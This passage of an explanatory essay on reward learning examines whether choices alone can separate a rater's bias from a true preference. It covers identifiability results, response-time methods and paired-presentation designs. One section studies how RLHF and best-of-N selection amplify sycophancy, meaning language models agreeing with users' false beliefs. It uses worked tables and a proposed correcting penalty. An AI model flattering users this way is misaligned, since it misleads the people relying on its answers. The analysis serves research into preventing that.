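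Chan and colleagues also found that bias can help a learner that knows about it. In one simulation, a driver merges into traffic, and the learner has to work out which of four rewards the driver has. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so their behaviour conveyed only 0.004 of a possible 1.39 units of information. The behaviour of drivers who planned only three steps ahead conveyed 0.70 units, because they went off the road to overtake when they cared enough about speed.

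The learner did not need an exact description of the bias. Knowing that a person was short-sighted, but not how short-sighted, was often enough to do better than the Boltzmann model. However, the researchers simulated all of these people and gave each one a single bias defined by a formula, and no such formula comes with real people.

### What optimisation does to a biased score

After fitting the scores, developers train a language model to raise them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how this step affects sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with a user's false belief. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

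In the ideal case, training with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model multiplies the starting probability π₀(y) of each answer y by an exponential function of its score r(y):

$$\pi_k(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)}}{Z}$$

Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and k is the strength of the optimisation. (The paper writes β for k, but it is unrelated to the rationality parameter.) At k = 0 the model is unchanged, and a higher k favours high-scoring answers more strongly.

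Let S be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The probability of agreement after training is the average of S·exp(kr) under the starting model, divided by Z. Since Z is itself the average of exp(kr), subtracting the original probability leaves a covariance:

$$\Pr\nolimits_k(S=1)-\Pr\nolimits_0(S=1) = \frac{\text{Cov}_0\left(S,\,e^{kr}\right)}{Z}$$

Training therefore increases sycophancy exactly when, among the starting model's own answers, agreement goes together with higher values of exp(kr). For weak optimisation, the change is approximately

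$$k\,p_0(1-p_0)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{correct}})$$

where p₀ is the original probability of agreement and the last bracket is the reward gap, the difference between the average scores of agreeing and correcting answers. A model that never agrees with the false belief (p₀ = 0) has nothing for training to amplify.

In the running example, let A be a correction and B an answer that agrees with the user. A is better by 1, but raters overvalue agreement by 1.5, so the reward model scores B 0.5 higher than A. Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time and all answers of the same type have the same score.

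| Optimisation strength k | Agreement, raters with no errors | Agreement, 20% of labels flip | Agreement, raters overvalue it by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 8% | 12% | 29% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 65% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.08% | 97% |

Stronger optimisation makes up for the slower improvement caused by random flips, but it makes the model worse when raters are biased. Training also amplifies the bias. The raters preferred agreement in 62% of comparisons, but the trained model agrees 97% of the time at the highest optimisation strength in the table.

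Developers can also leave the model unchanged, generate N answers and keep the one with the highest score. This method, known as best-of-N, amplifies the bias in a similar way. In the example, the chosen answer agrees with the user whenever at least one of the N answers does, so the probability of agreement is 1 − 0.8ᴺ, which is 59% for four answers and 97% for sixteen.

In practice, scores vary within each type of answer, and under strong optimisation the rare, extremely high scores matter most. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and 1% score 3. Agreement has the higher average score, and training at k = 1 raises it from 20% to 36% of answers. At k = 3, agreement falls to 6% because training strongly favours the few corrections that score 3. Similarly, rare agreeing answers with very high scores could make agreement more common even if corrections scored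 higher on average. The gap in average reward therefore does not always predict the effect of strong optimisation.

### How rater bias creates the reward gap

Optimisation only amplifies a gap that is already in the reward. To trace the gap back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look at comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each pair, they convert the share of raters who prefer agreement into log-odds, then average the log-odds over all pairs. If a Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, each log-odds equals the difference between the two answers' scores, so the average equals the reward gap. In the running example, raters choose agreement 62% of the time, so the log-odds and the reward gap are both 0.5.

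Averaging log-odds can favour a different answer from counting wins. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 70% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement wins 63% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds are 0.85 for the ordinary answers and −9.2 for the bad ones, for a weighted average of about −0.16, so the reward gap favours correction even though raters usually prefer agreement.

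Even if the Bradley-Terry model fits poorly, the bias in the raters' choices carries over to the reward as long as the bias is large compared with the model's errors. When the errors are too large, the bias can reverse direction in the reward. In one example from the paper, no set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices among four answers. The average log-odds of those choices favour agreement by 0.32, but the fitted scores favour correction by 0.07.

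The paper offers two possible reasons raters might lean towards agreement. A supportive answer may feel better, or the rater may share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions are common, reward models should become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers. The paper does not test this conjecture.

Shapira and colleagues measured how common reward gaps are, using factual questions to which they had added a sign of the user's opinion, such as a wrong guess or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This proportion was similar for all three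 models, so greater size did not solve the problem.

These reward models still scored the correction higher on most prompts. The measured gaps may also partly reflect style, because the instructions to agree could have produced warmer or more confident answers, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. Some prompts do not involve a false belief, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

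The researchers next applied best-of-N to answers from a different language model. Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where the reward model had scored agreement higher, and fell on the others. This confirms that the direction of the reward gap holds for another model's answers, but the test is not very demanding because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. They also found that a model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version it started from. None of these experiments measured the raters' own bias, so the link between that bias and the reward gap rests on the mathematics and on earlier work. A 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness.

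Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the running example, a penalty of 0.5 keeps agreement at 20% however strong the optimisation. Training on the true utilities at k = 4 would have reduced agreement to 0.5%. That reduction would require a penalty of 1.5, the full size of the raters' bias, and the size of the bias cannot be determined from the fitted scores.

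## Can choices alone tell a bias from a preference?

An observer generally can't tell a bias from a preference using choices alone. In the running example, which has logistic noise and a single pair of options, a biased chooser and an unbiased one can both pick A 38% of the time. Assuming less about the noise, comparing many options, or watching everything a person does doesn't solve the problem unless the observer also makes an assumption about the chooser that the choices can't confirm.

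### Noise of unknown shape

Suppose a learner knows only that the noise averages zero. Option x is worse than option y by 1, and the noise in the difference between them takes one of two values:

| Probability | True difference (x − y) | Noise | Perceived difference | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | −1 | +2 | +1 | x |
| 25% | −1 | −6 | −7 | y |

The noise averages 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 6 = 0, so by the convention used here the chooser has no bias, yet it picks x, the worse option, 75% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model would score x 1.10 higher than y, and a majority of 101 votes would almost certainly pick x. Someone who could observe the perceived differences could average them to get the true difference, −1. But a vote records only which option seemed better, so an occasion when x seemed worse by 7 counts the same as one when it seemed better by 1.

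The same construction works for other numbers. Let v be the true difference between x and y, and let p be any probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the noise equals a with probability p, and −ap/(1 − p) otherwise. The noise then averages zero for any a. If a is large enough, the noise always outweighs v, so the chooser takes x with probability p regardless of v. The table uses v = −1, p = 0.75 and a = 2. With a = 200, the chooser would still take x 75% of the time if x were worse by 100.

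*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) states the general result, which it describes as well known among specialists. If the noise averages zero but can otherwise have any shape, choice probabilities reveal no preference between any two options. The paper's version requires noise without gaps in its range, so the result does not depend on noise with only two values.

Assumptions about noise have changed the conclusions of real studies. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite Buschena and Zilberman (2000), who analysed one dataset in two ways. When they assumed the same amount of noise in every choice, the data favoured alternatives to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. When they let the amount vary, no alternative improved on the standard theory. Uneven noise can therefore look like a systematic departure from rational choice.

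Lopsided noise can also arise when a person's tastes vary from one occasion to the next. In an example from the same paper, a person chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a lottery with a 1-in-20 chance of 20. The person values an amount m at m^α, where α is drawn uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 on each occasion. The lottery has the higher expected utility whenever α is above 1, so the person chooses it 40% of the time. Averaged over all values of α, however, the lottery's expected utility is higher by 0.05, because it can exceed the payment's utility by as much as 2.31 but never falls short by more than 0.83. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would conclude that the person prefers the certain payment.

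This example is less conclusive than it looks. It gives a payment of 1 the same utility on every occasion, but utility has no natural unit. If the analyst instead gives a payment of 20 a utility of 1 on every occasion, the person's choices stay the same, but the average difference becomes −0.05, so the certain payment now has the higher average utility. When tastes vary, the average depends on how the analyst compares utility between occasions, which is a decision about what V means.

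### What a median of zero is enough for

Symmetric noise removes the problem. If errors in either direction are equally likely and small errors can occur, people choose the option with the higher average perceived utility more than half the time.

Manski's maximum score estimator, which looks for the utilities that correctly predict the most choices, needs even less. Rosen and Ura (2024), in *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand*, set out the model behind it. Each option has recorded features, such as price and travel time, and the learner wants to know how much weight each feature has in people's choices. The noise must have a median of zero for every combination of features. Errors may still be larger in one direction than in the other, and their spread may change from one choice to the next. The estimator picks the weights

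$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_{w} \sum_i (2Y_i - 1)\,\mathbf{1}\{X_i w \ge 0\}$$

where X_i is the difference in features between the two options in choice i, and Y_i is 1 if the person took the first option and 0 otherwise. Whenever the weights w favour the first option, the sum goes up by 1 if the person took it and down by 1 if not.

Suppose a taxi is ten minutes faster than the bus. People usually take the taxi when it costs $4 more than the bus, but usually take the bus when the taxi costs $6 more. If the noise in their choices has a median of zero, they act as if ten minutes were worth between $4 and $6, whatever the shape of its distribution.

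To narrow this range to a single value, the learner would need prices that vary continuously. The usual conditions for a unique answer also require at least one feature to take arbitrarily large values, as Rosen and Ura explain. Even then, the data determine the weights only up to a common multiple, since doubling all of them changes no prediction. The learner also gives up some predictive power, so it may find that ten minutes are worth $5 but can't predict how many people will take the taxi at $3. Halving the estimate's error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for a standard logit model.

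Assuming that the median error is zero rules out steady bias in advance rather than detecting it. In the example with x and y, the average error is zero but the median error is +2. Someone who defined bias by the median error would say this chooser overvalues x.

*Binary classification with the maximum score model and linear programming* (Horowitz and Lee, 2025) uses a more general model in which another known quantile can replace the median. This lets the learner use a dividing line other than 50% if it knows how often the chooser would take each option when both were equally good. The chooser who overvalues B by 1.5 would take A only 18% of the time in that case. A learner that knew this could correctly conclude that A is better because the chooser actually takes it 38% of the time. But to find the 18%, the learner would need comparisons between options that it already knew to be equally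 good.

### The same problem in games

Game theorists face a similar difficulty with quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. It adds a random term to each player's payoff from each action. Every player then takes the action that seems best, given how often the others take each of theirs. This model often fits laboratory behaviour much better than Nash equilibrium, in which nobody makes errors. In 2004 Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed that it replace Nash equilibrium as the standard benchmark.

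Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) showed in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, unless the modeller restricts the noise further, quantal response equilibrium can explain any distribution of behaviour in any game that a table of actions and payoffs can describe. A good fit may therefore be very weak evidence for the theory.

In a prisoner's dilemma where defecting always pays 1 more than cooperating, adding the noise from the earlier table to the payoff from cooperating makes each player cooperate 75% of the time. This is an equilibrium because the advantage of defecting doesn't depend on what the other player does. Different noise would make 5% or 95% cooperation an equilibrium too.

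The result still holds if the noise terms for different actions must be independent, or if they must all have the same distribution. Haile and colleagues prove the second case with a construction that can produce the +2 and −6 used above. In this example, the noise in defecting is uniform between −4 and 4. The noise in cooperating is 2 higher, unless that would exceed 4, in which case it is 6 lower. Both terms are then uniform between −4 and 4, but the difference between them is +2 three-quarters of the time and −6 otherwise. If the terms must be both independent and identically distributed, the difference between any two is symmetric around zero, so this construction no longer works.

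The argument also applies to one person choosing alone. Haile and colleagues stress that in that case the data contain no information about the underlying payoffs, not even a range of possible values. This matters little in the laboratory, where the experimenters set the payoffs, but a model learning what people value isn't given them.

The theory is testable only if researchers assume something about how the noise changes between games. For example, if the noise distribution stays the same when payoffs change, players can't take an action less often when its expected payoff rises and those of the other actions stay the same. But the distribution may not stay the same. Haile and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey that tested this assumption and rejected it.

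### A bias tied to a feature

Comparing many options might seem more promising, because biases often follow a pattern. If annotators overrate long answers, the same tendency should show up in thousands of comparisons, and a model could include a term for it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, examine a Bradley-Terry model with such a term. If a judge sees answer i first and answer j second, the model gives the probability of choosing i as

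$$P(i \text{ over } j) = F\big(V_i - V_j + c(\ell_i - \ell_j) + \kappa\big)$$

F is the logistic function, V is an answer's true quality, and ℓ is a feature such as length. The coefficient c measures how much the judge overrates each unit of the feature, so cℓ replaces b. The last term, κ, is a preference for whichever answer comes first.

Now choose any number δ, add δℓ to every quality score and subtract δ from c:

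$$(V_i + \delta \ell_i) - (V_j + \delta \ell_j) + (c - \delta)(\ell_i - \ell_j) = V_i - V_j + c(\ell_i - \ell_j)$$

The two changes cancel, so every choice probability stays the same. In the running example, B is 300 words longer than A, and the chooser overrates answers by 0.5 per extra hundred words. With A's quality fixed at 1, all of these explanations fit equally well:

| δ | Quality of B | Bias per hundred words (c) | Which answer is better? | Choices of A |
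|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 | A, by 2.5 | 38% |
| 0 (the truth) | 0 | 0.5 | A, by 1 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | B, by 0.5 | 38% |
| 1 | 3 | −0.5 | B, by 2 | 38% |

In the last row, the chooser underrates long answers. The choices don't even show whether the bias favours length or brevity.

More answers don't help, because each one adds an unknown quality score that can offset the change. With 30 answers, the model has 32 unknowns: 30 quality scores, c and κ. The comparisons determine only 30 combinations of them. They leave open the constant that can be added to all Bradley-Terry scores and the trade-off between quality and bias.

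Xu and colleagues checked this on comparisons by four language models. They used 48 pools of answers, half of them terse and half with elaborate wording that added no content. In each pool they moved the bias coefficient by up to 1 in either direction, refitted everything else, and measured the change in log-likelihood. The change was 0.0000 in every pool, although the largest pool had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

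This result follows necessarily from the algebra, so the experiment is best seen as a check on the calculation. An earlier version of the test shows how easily an analyst could go wrong. The researchers moved the coefficient without refitting the quality scores, and the likelihood fell sharply, which could have been mistaken for strong evidence about the bias. The judges were language models, but the algebra is the same for human annotators. It should also apply to most reward models, since a neural network can usually compute an answer's length from its text and include it in the score.

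The researchers relate their mathematics to a problem that statisticians have known since the 1940s, and say that they offer "no theorem that would surprise a psychometrician". They complain that people correct the scores of language-model judges as if they had learned the size of the bias from the data.

### Why position is different from length

The preference for the first answer, κ, can be identified from choices alone because the same two answers can appear in either order. Suppose κ is 0.8 in the running example. When A comes first, the log-odds of choosing it are −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, so the chooser takes it 57% of the time. When B comes first, the log-odds of choosing A are −0.5 − 0.8 = −1.3, so the chooser takes A 21% of the time. Half the gap between the two log-odds is 0.8, the position bias. Their average is −0.5, which excludes the position bias but still includes the bias towards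 length.

Swapping the order of the answers changes only their positions. Length can't be varied this way, because an ordinary dataset contains each answer at only one length. The calculation also assumes that an answer is equally good in either position. Hardly anyone would dispute this assumption about V, but the choices don't establish it.

The corresponding assumption about length is much more doubtful. Software that fits the model usually penalises large coefficients, so it returns a single value of c even though every value fits the comparisons equally well. Xu and colleagues show that the penalty attributes to bias any part of the scores that varies with the feature. This is correct only if true quality is unrelated to the feature. Suppose scores rise by 0.5 per hundred words, of which 0.3 reflects better content and 0.2 reflects bias. A full correction would remove all 0.5 and so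 underrate long answers by 0.3 per hundred words.

Both outcomes occurred in the experiments. When the researchers built answers whose elaborate wording was unrelated to their accuracy, the correction raised the share of the best answers that the method found by 0.20 to 0.32 for five biased judges. On SummEval, a set of summaries that people had rated for quality, longer summaries tended to have higher ratings, and the correction lowered the share from 0.52 to 0.43. Distinguishing these situations requires trusted labels or specially designed comparisons.

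### An unknown planner

Both results so far assume that the chooser takes whichever option has the highest perceived utility. People can also go wrong by forgetting, planning badly or holding false beliefs. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore allows any planner, however irrational. It also gives the learner exactly what the person would do in every situation, which is far more data than a learner could ever have in practice.

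Even so, any reward function fits any behaviour. For each reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and simply produces the observed actions. The proof is trivial, as the paper admits, but it leaves the learner with explanations such as these:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Ignores the reward and produces the observed actions |
| 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
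| −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann call these explanations degenerate. In the second one, nobody makes mistakes, so a diner who orders the large portion every week and then complains about it must have wanted both to order it and to complain.

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a learner can remove much of its uncertainty about a perfectly rational agent by watching the agent in many different environments. More observation doesn't help here, because the learner already knows what the person would do everywhere.

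The possible loss is large. Let R be the reward function with the greatest gap between its best and worst plans. If the learner's plan falls short of the best by less than half that gap under R, it falls short by more than half when R is reversed, because the best and worst plans change places. Both reward functions fit the person's behaviour, so whatever plan the learner adopts, it can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

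### Why simplicity doesn't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists prefer the simpler ones. A learner could likewise choose the simplest combination of planner and reward function that fits the observed choices. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour is a million bits long. Applying an explanation's planner to its reward function also reproduces the behaviour, and the instruction to do so might take 100 bits. No explanation can then be shorter than 999,900 bits, because a shorter one plus the instruction would reproduce the behaviour in under a million bits. A degenerate explanation needs only the million-bit program and a brief addition, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever this program does", so it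 is almost as simple as any explanation can be.

The true explanation also has a mirror image. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the reward function before passing it to p. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

A person who tries to maximize a reward function R, with all the usual human errors, behaves exactly like one who has the opposite reward function, −R, and tries to minimize it with the same errors. Two extra minus signs hardly lengthen the program that describes the person, so a learner can't use simplicity to decide whether to give people what they want or the opposite.

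One of the paper's examples shows how opposite motives can lead to the same action. Alice has a strong hand at poker, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls rather than folds. She may want the money and expect to win because her cards are good. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and expect to lose because he seems confident. Seeing what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards would help to tell these motives apart. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who interpret each other's behaviour in this way already assume a great deal about how others think.

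The paper also conjectures that the true explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. A realistic account of human error has to include many details, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that participants disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known problem involving gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The problem of the reversed reward remains even if the conjecture is false.

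### Objections to the planner result

One of several objections that Armstrong and Mindermann raise themselves is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the single character "0", which would make the theorem false. They respond by considering only "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can carry out basic operations such as reversing a reward function or finding the action with the highest reward, but they have no precise definition of how short the programs must be. Even so, the objection does little to help a learner, since only someone who already knew the true explanation could design the language that favours it.

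The paper also describes two of its main claims as "semi-formal". The proofs about the degenerate explanations and the reversed reward are rigorous once someone has chosen a language and decided what counts as a small difference in length. The argument that the true explanation is complex is mostly qualitative, because nobody has formally defined a reasonable account of human rationality.

Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help the learner. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three explanations in the table, but a learner could then combine them, using one in some situations and another in the rest. This requirement also wouldn't exclude the reversed reward, since a minus sign adds almost no complexity to the planner or the reward function.

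A more serious objection is that people constantly infer what others want and notice when they make mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because they include views about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Shared assumptions explain why people can agree, but agreement doesn't show that the assumptions are correct. The objection does show that workable assumptions exist, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of them, with enough data, would be sufficient.

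A learner can exclude a lot by assuming only that people get more of what they value than they would by acting at random. This excludes a reward of zero for everything and, provided people really do better than chance, the reversed reward. It doesn't exclude the explanation in which people intend everything they do, and it doesn't settle the running example, where the chooser takes the better option only 38% of the time. There, the assumption rules out the true explanation if it has to hold for every pair of options, and allows both explanations if it only has to hold on average.

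## What further evidence separates a bias from a preference?

Choices alone can't show whether a person prefers an option or misperceives it, so researchers need other evidence. They can record how long people take to choose, change how the options look, or compare people who know more about the options with people who know less. They can also collect a few labels they have reason to trust, or ask people what they believe. Each kind of evidence requires its own assumption, but some of these assumptions are easier to defend than a guess about the distribution of noise that can't be observed.

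### Response times

People decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. Psychologists have found this both for questions with right answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, and for matters of taste, such as favourite colours. The speed of a choice is therefore a clue to how large the difference seemed, which the choice alone doesn't show.

In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turn this regularity into a test. They assume that a larger perceived difference, in either direction, always produces a faster choice. Let p be the share of occasions on which a person takes x over y. Let F_x(t) be the share of the choices of x that take at most t seconds, and F_y(t) the same for y. If the noise averages zero, x is at least as good as y whenever

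$$F_y(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_x(t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

In other words, within any time limit, the person chooses x at least as often as y. If p is 50%, choices of y must be no faster than choices of x, but if p is 75%, they can be somewhat faster, because F_y can then be up to three times F_x.

To see why this works, write D for the perceived difference between x and y on a given occasion. Each time limit corresponds to some size c, such that the person answers in time when D is at least c in either direction. The condition therefore means that D is above c at least as often as it is below −c, for every c. The average of D is

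$$E[D] = \int_0^\infty \big[P(D \ge c) - P(D \le -c)\big]\,dc$$

and since the bracket is never negative, neither is the average. The learner doesn't need to know which c belongs to which time limit.

Suppose a choice takes 7/|D| seconds. The first row below is the earlier example of lopsided noise, where x is worse than y by 1 but is chosen 75% of the time. The other rows are the running example, first without and then with the overvaluation of B.

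| Chooser | Choices within 2 seconds | Choices within 7 seconds | All choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided noise, x worse by 1 | x 0%, y 25% | x 75%, y 25% | x 75%, y 25% |
| A better by 1, no bias | A 8%, B 1% | A 50%, B 12% | A 73%, B 27% |
| A better by 1, B overvalued by 1.5 | A 2%, B 5% | A 18%, B 38% | A 38%, B 62% |

In the first row, y leads early and x leads later, so the criterion is inconclusive. That improves on a majority vote, which wrongly picks x, but it doesn't show that y is better. Given the exact link between time and perceived difference, a learner could convert 7 seconds into a difference of 1 and 1 second into a difference of 7. The average would then be 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 7 = −1, the true value. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) makes the general point that an analyst with perfect knowledge of this link could recover the whole distribution of the hidden variable, while weaker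 assumptions are enough for some of its properties.

In the second row A leads at every time limit, so the criterion correctly picks A. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the criterion always finds the right preference when the noise is symmetric around the true difference. It also does so for data from standard drift-diffusion models, in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold. An analyst who assumes the logistic formula will therefore reach the same preference with the criterion if the formula is right, and will avoid a mistake if it is wrong.

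In the third row, B leads at every time limit, so the criterion picks B, although A is better. The criterion recovers the sign of the average perceived difference, and that average equals the true difference only if people have no steady misperception. Someone who really preferred B by 0.5 would make the same choices at the same speeds. Response times remove the need to assume a shape for the noise, but they can't reveal b.

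Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that when a change in presentation reverses people's choices, the criterion might help detect which presentation brings out their true preferences. This could work if lopsided noise causes the reversal. But if each presentation adds its own steady misperception, the criterion can be satisfied under both and indicate opposite preferences. *Who Likes It More?*, which applies response times to group preferences in surveys, describes a method that also quantifies "response biases". Any such method would need a further assumption to identify a bias that simply adds to perceived utility, because that bias affects choices and response times exactly as a preference would.

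### How well response times predict choices

Response times can also rank two options that a person has never compared, provided that the noise is symmetric. Suppose A is better than a third option Z by 2, and B is better than Z by 1. Comparing B with Z is much less noisy, so the person chooses B over Z 90% of the time but A over Z only 80%. Ranking the options by choice frequency would wrongly put B above A.

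With symmetric noise, the perceived difference exceeds its average on half of all occasions. The response time for the average difference is therefore the time by which the person has picked the favourite on half of all occasions. With the same illustrative formula, this time is 3.5 seconds for A against Z and 7 seconds for B against Z. The shorter time indicates the larger difference, so A is better than B. Average response times would not work, because the calculation has to use a different point in the distribution of response times for each pair.

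This version of the method has done well in tests. For snacks, it correctly predicted 80.7% of choices between pairs left out of the estimation (Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, 2021). Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2023), in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, then tested it on two existing datasets of choices between lotteries. In one, 60 participants made 960 choices each, including 12 repetitions of every pair under each of four conditions. In the other, 30 participants saw ten pairs 20 times each and had four seconds per choice. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from comparisons with one reference lottery and predicted the remaining choices.

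| Dataset | Correct predictions with response times | Best of four standard methods |
|---|---|---|
| 60 participants | 76% | 60% |
| 30 participants | 72% | 59% |

The response-time method's advantage may come partly from its flexibility instead of from the timing. It can rank the lotteries in any order, whereas the standard methods fit each person's utility with a curve that has a single parameter for risk aversion. The advantage disappeared when Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani predicted how often people would choose each lottery, which requires assuming that the noise has the same shape in every pair. In the larger dataset, the response-time predictions were off by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 14 for the best standard method.

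As with any test on new choices by the same people, this accuracy says nothing about bias.

### Response times and agreement in reward models

Preference datasets for language models rarely contain repeated choices by the same person, so developers can't apply the criterion directly. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) uses response times more loosely, as a sign of how strongly an annotator prefers one answer. Annotators differ in speed, and long texts take longer to read, so the method compares times only within groups, such as one annotator's comparisons.

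Within each group, ResponseRank sorts the comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to reproduce that order. Let s₁ be the score difference between the chosen and the rejected answer in the faster of two comparisons, and s₂ the difference in the slower one. The model maximises

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

The first factor is the probability that the faster comparison ranks above both the slower one and a fixed entry with a score of zero. The second is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability for the slower comparison. With score differences of s₁ = 2 for the faster comparison and s₂ = 1 for the slower one, the product is 0.49. Swapping the two differences lowers it to 0.22, although plain Bradley-Terry would rate both cases equally. Training therefore gives faster choices larger score differences. For a group with only one comparison,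 the formula reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry, so developers can mix data with and without response times.

In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched Bradley-Terry's accuracy with 61% to 83% of the data. For real response times, Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers judged answers to 5,323 prompts, with four judgements per comparison. These times gave no useful information about the strength of preference. A likely reason is that annotators also had to rate several aspects of the answers and justify their choices, which took time that had little to do with how close the decision was.

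Treating comparisons on which all four annotators agreed as stronger preferences than divided ones raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points. The model also needed about 30% less data to match the standard model. Using the annotators' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" raised the score by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

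Agreement among annotators helps a learner estimate V + b with less data, but it could make a shared bias harder to notice. If every annotator overrates long answers, they will agree most when one answer is much longer, and the method will treat those comparisons as the strongest preferences.

### Changing the presentation

A more direct way to measure a misperception is to change the feature suspected of causing it while keeping the content the same. Xu and colleagues do this with what they call a paired rendering design. Where an ordinary dataset contains each answer at only one length, the paired design presents the same content twice, once tersely and once with elaborate wording that adds no information. The two versions share one quality score V, so in a comparison between them it cancels:

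$$\ln\frac{P(\text{long})}{P(\text{short})} = c(\ell_{\text{long}} - \ell_{\text{short}}) + \kappa$$

As before, c is the bias per unit of length ℓ, and κ is the preference for whichever answer comes first (here the long one). Averaging over both orders removes κ.

In the running example, B is 300 words longer than A, and the chooser overrates answers by 0.5 per extra hundred words. If an experimenter adds 300 empty words to an answer and offers the chooser both versions, the chooser will take the longer one 82% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.5. Adding 1.5 to the fitted difference of −0.5 between A and B gives the true difference of 1.

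Xu and colleagues applied their likelihood test to such pools in two ways and measured the evidence about c in nats, a unit of log-likelihood. The "unpaired" analysis treats each version as a separate answer with its own quality.

| Contents, each in two versions | Evidence about c, unpaired | Evidence about c, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0000 nats | 10.8 nats |
| 15 | 0.0000 nats | 30.8 nats |
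| 25 | 0.0000 nats | 75.3 nats |
| 40 | 0.0000 nats | 172.7 nats |

A gain of 10.8 nats means the recorded choices are about 49,000 times as probable under one value of c as under another. The judges were language models, but the same cancellation works with human annotators.

The calculation assumes that the added words are worthless to the reader. If some make the answer clearer, c will include a legitimate preference. The result also applies only to the kind of wording the experimenter tried. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, chose the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time, yet the researchers found that judges penalised obvious filler. A correction based on the bias measured with impressive-sounding clauses may therefore be wrong for answers that are long for other reasons.

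Economists have used the same idea in shops. American price tags usually leave out sales tax, which the cashier adds at the till. In *Salience and Taxation*, Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009) put tags that included the tax on about 750 products in a grocery store for three weeks. The tax itself did not change, but sales of these products fell by about 8% relative to other products and other stores. A survey suggested that most shoppers already knew which goods carried sales tax, so they had apparently failed to think of it when the tags left it out.

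The researchers compared this fall with shoppers' usual response to price changes and estimated that people ordinarily react to the tax as if it were about 35% of its actual size. On a $10 item taxed at 7.375%, they overlook about 48 of the 74 cents in tax. This error is a misperception in the sense used here because it recurs on every shopping trip and disappears when the price tag shows the tax.

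This estimate assumes that the new tags made people fully aware of the tax and did nothing else, though an unfamiliar tag might also have put some people off. Hardly anyone would argue that shoppers like a product more because its tag omits part of the price, so the case for calling the difference a bias is much stronger here than it is for answer length.

### Comparing choosers who know more

Sometimes an experimenter can't change the presentation but can compare people who know more about the options with people who know less. Store-brand headache pills contain the same active ingredients as national brands and cost less. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) found that the average shopper still bought the national brand 26% of the time, compared with 9% for pharmacists.

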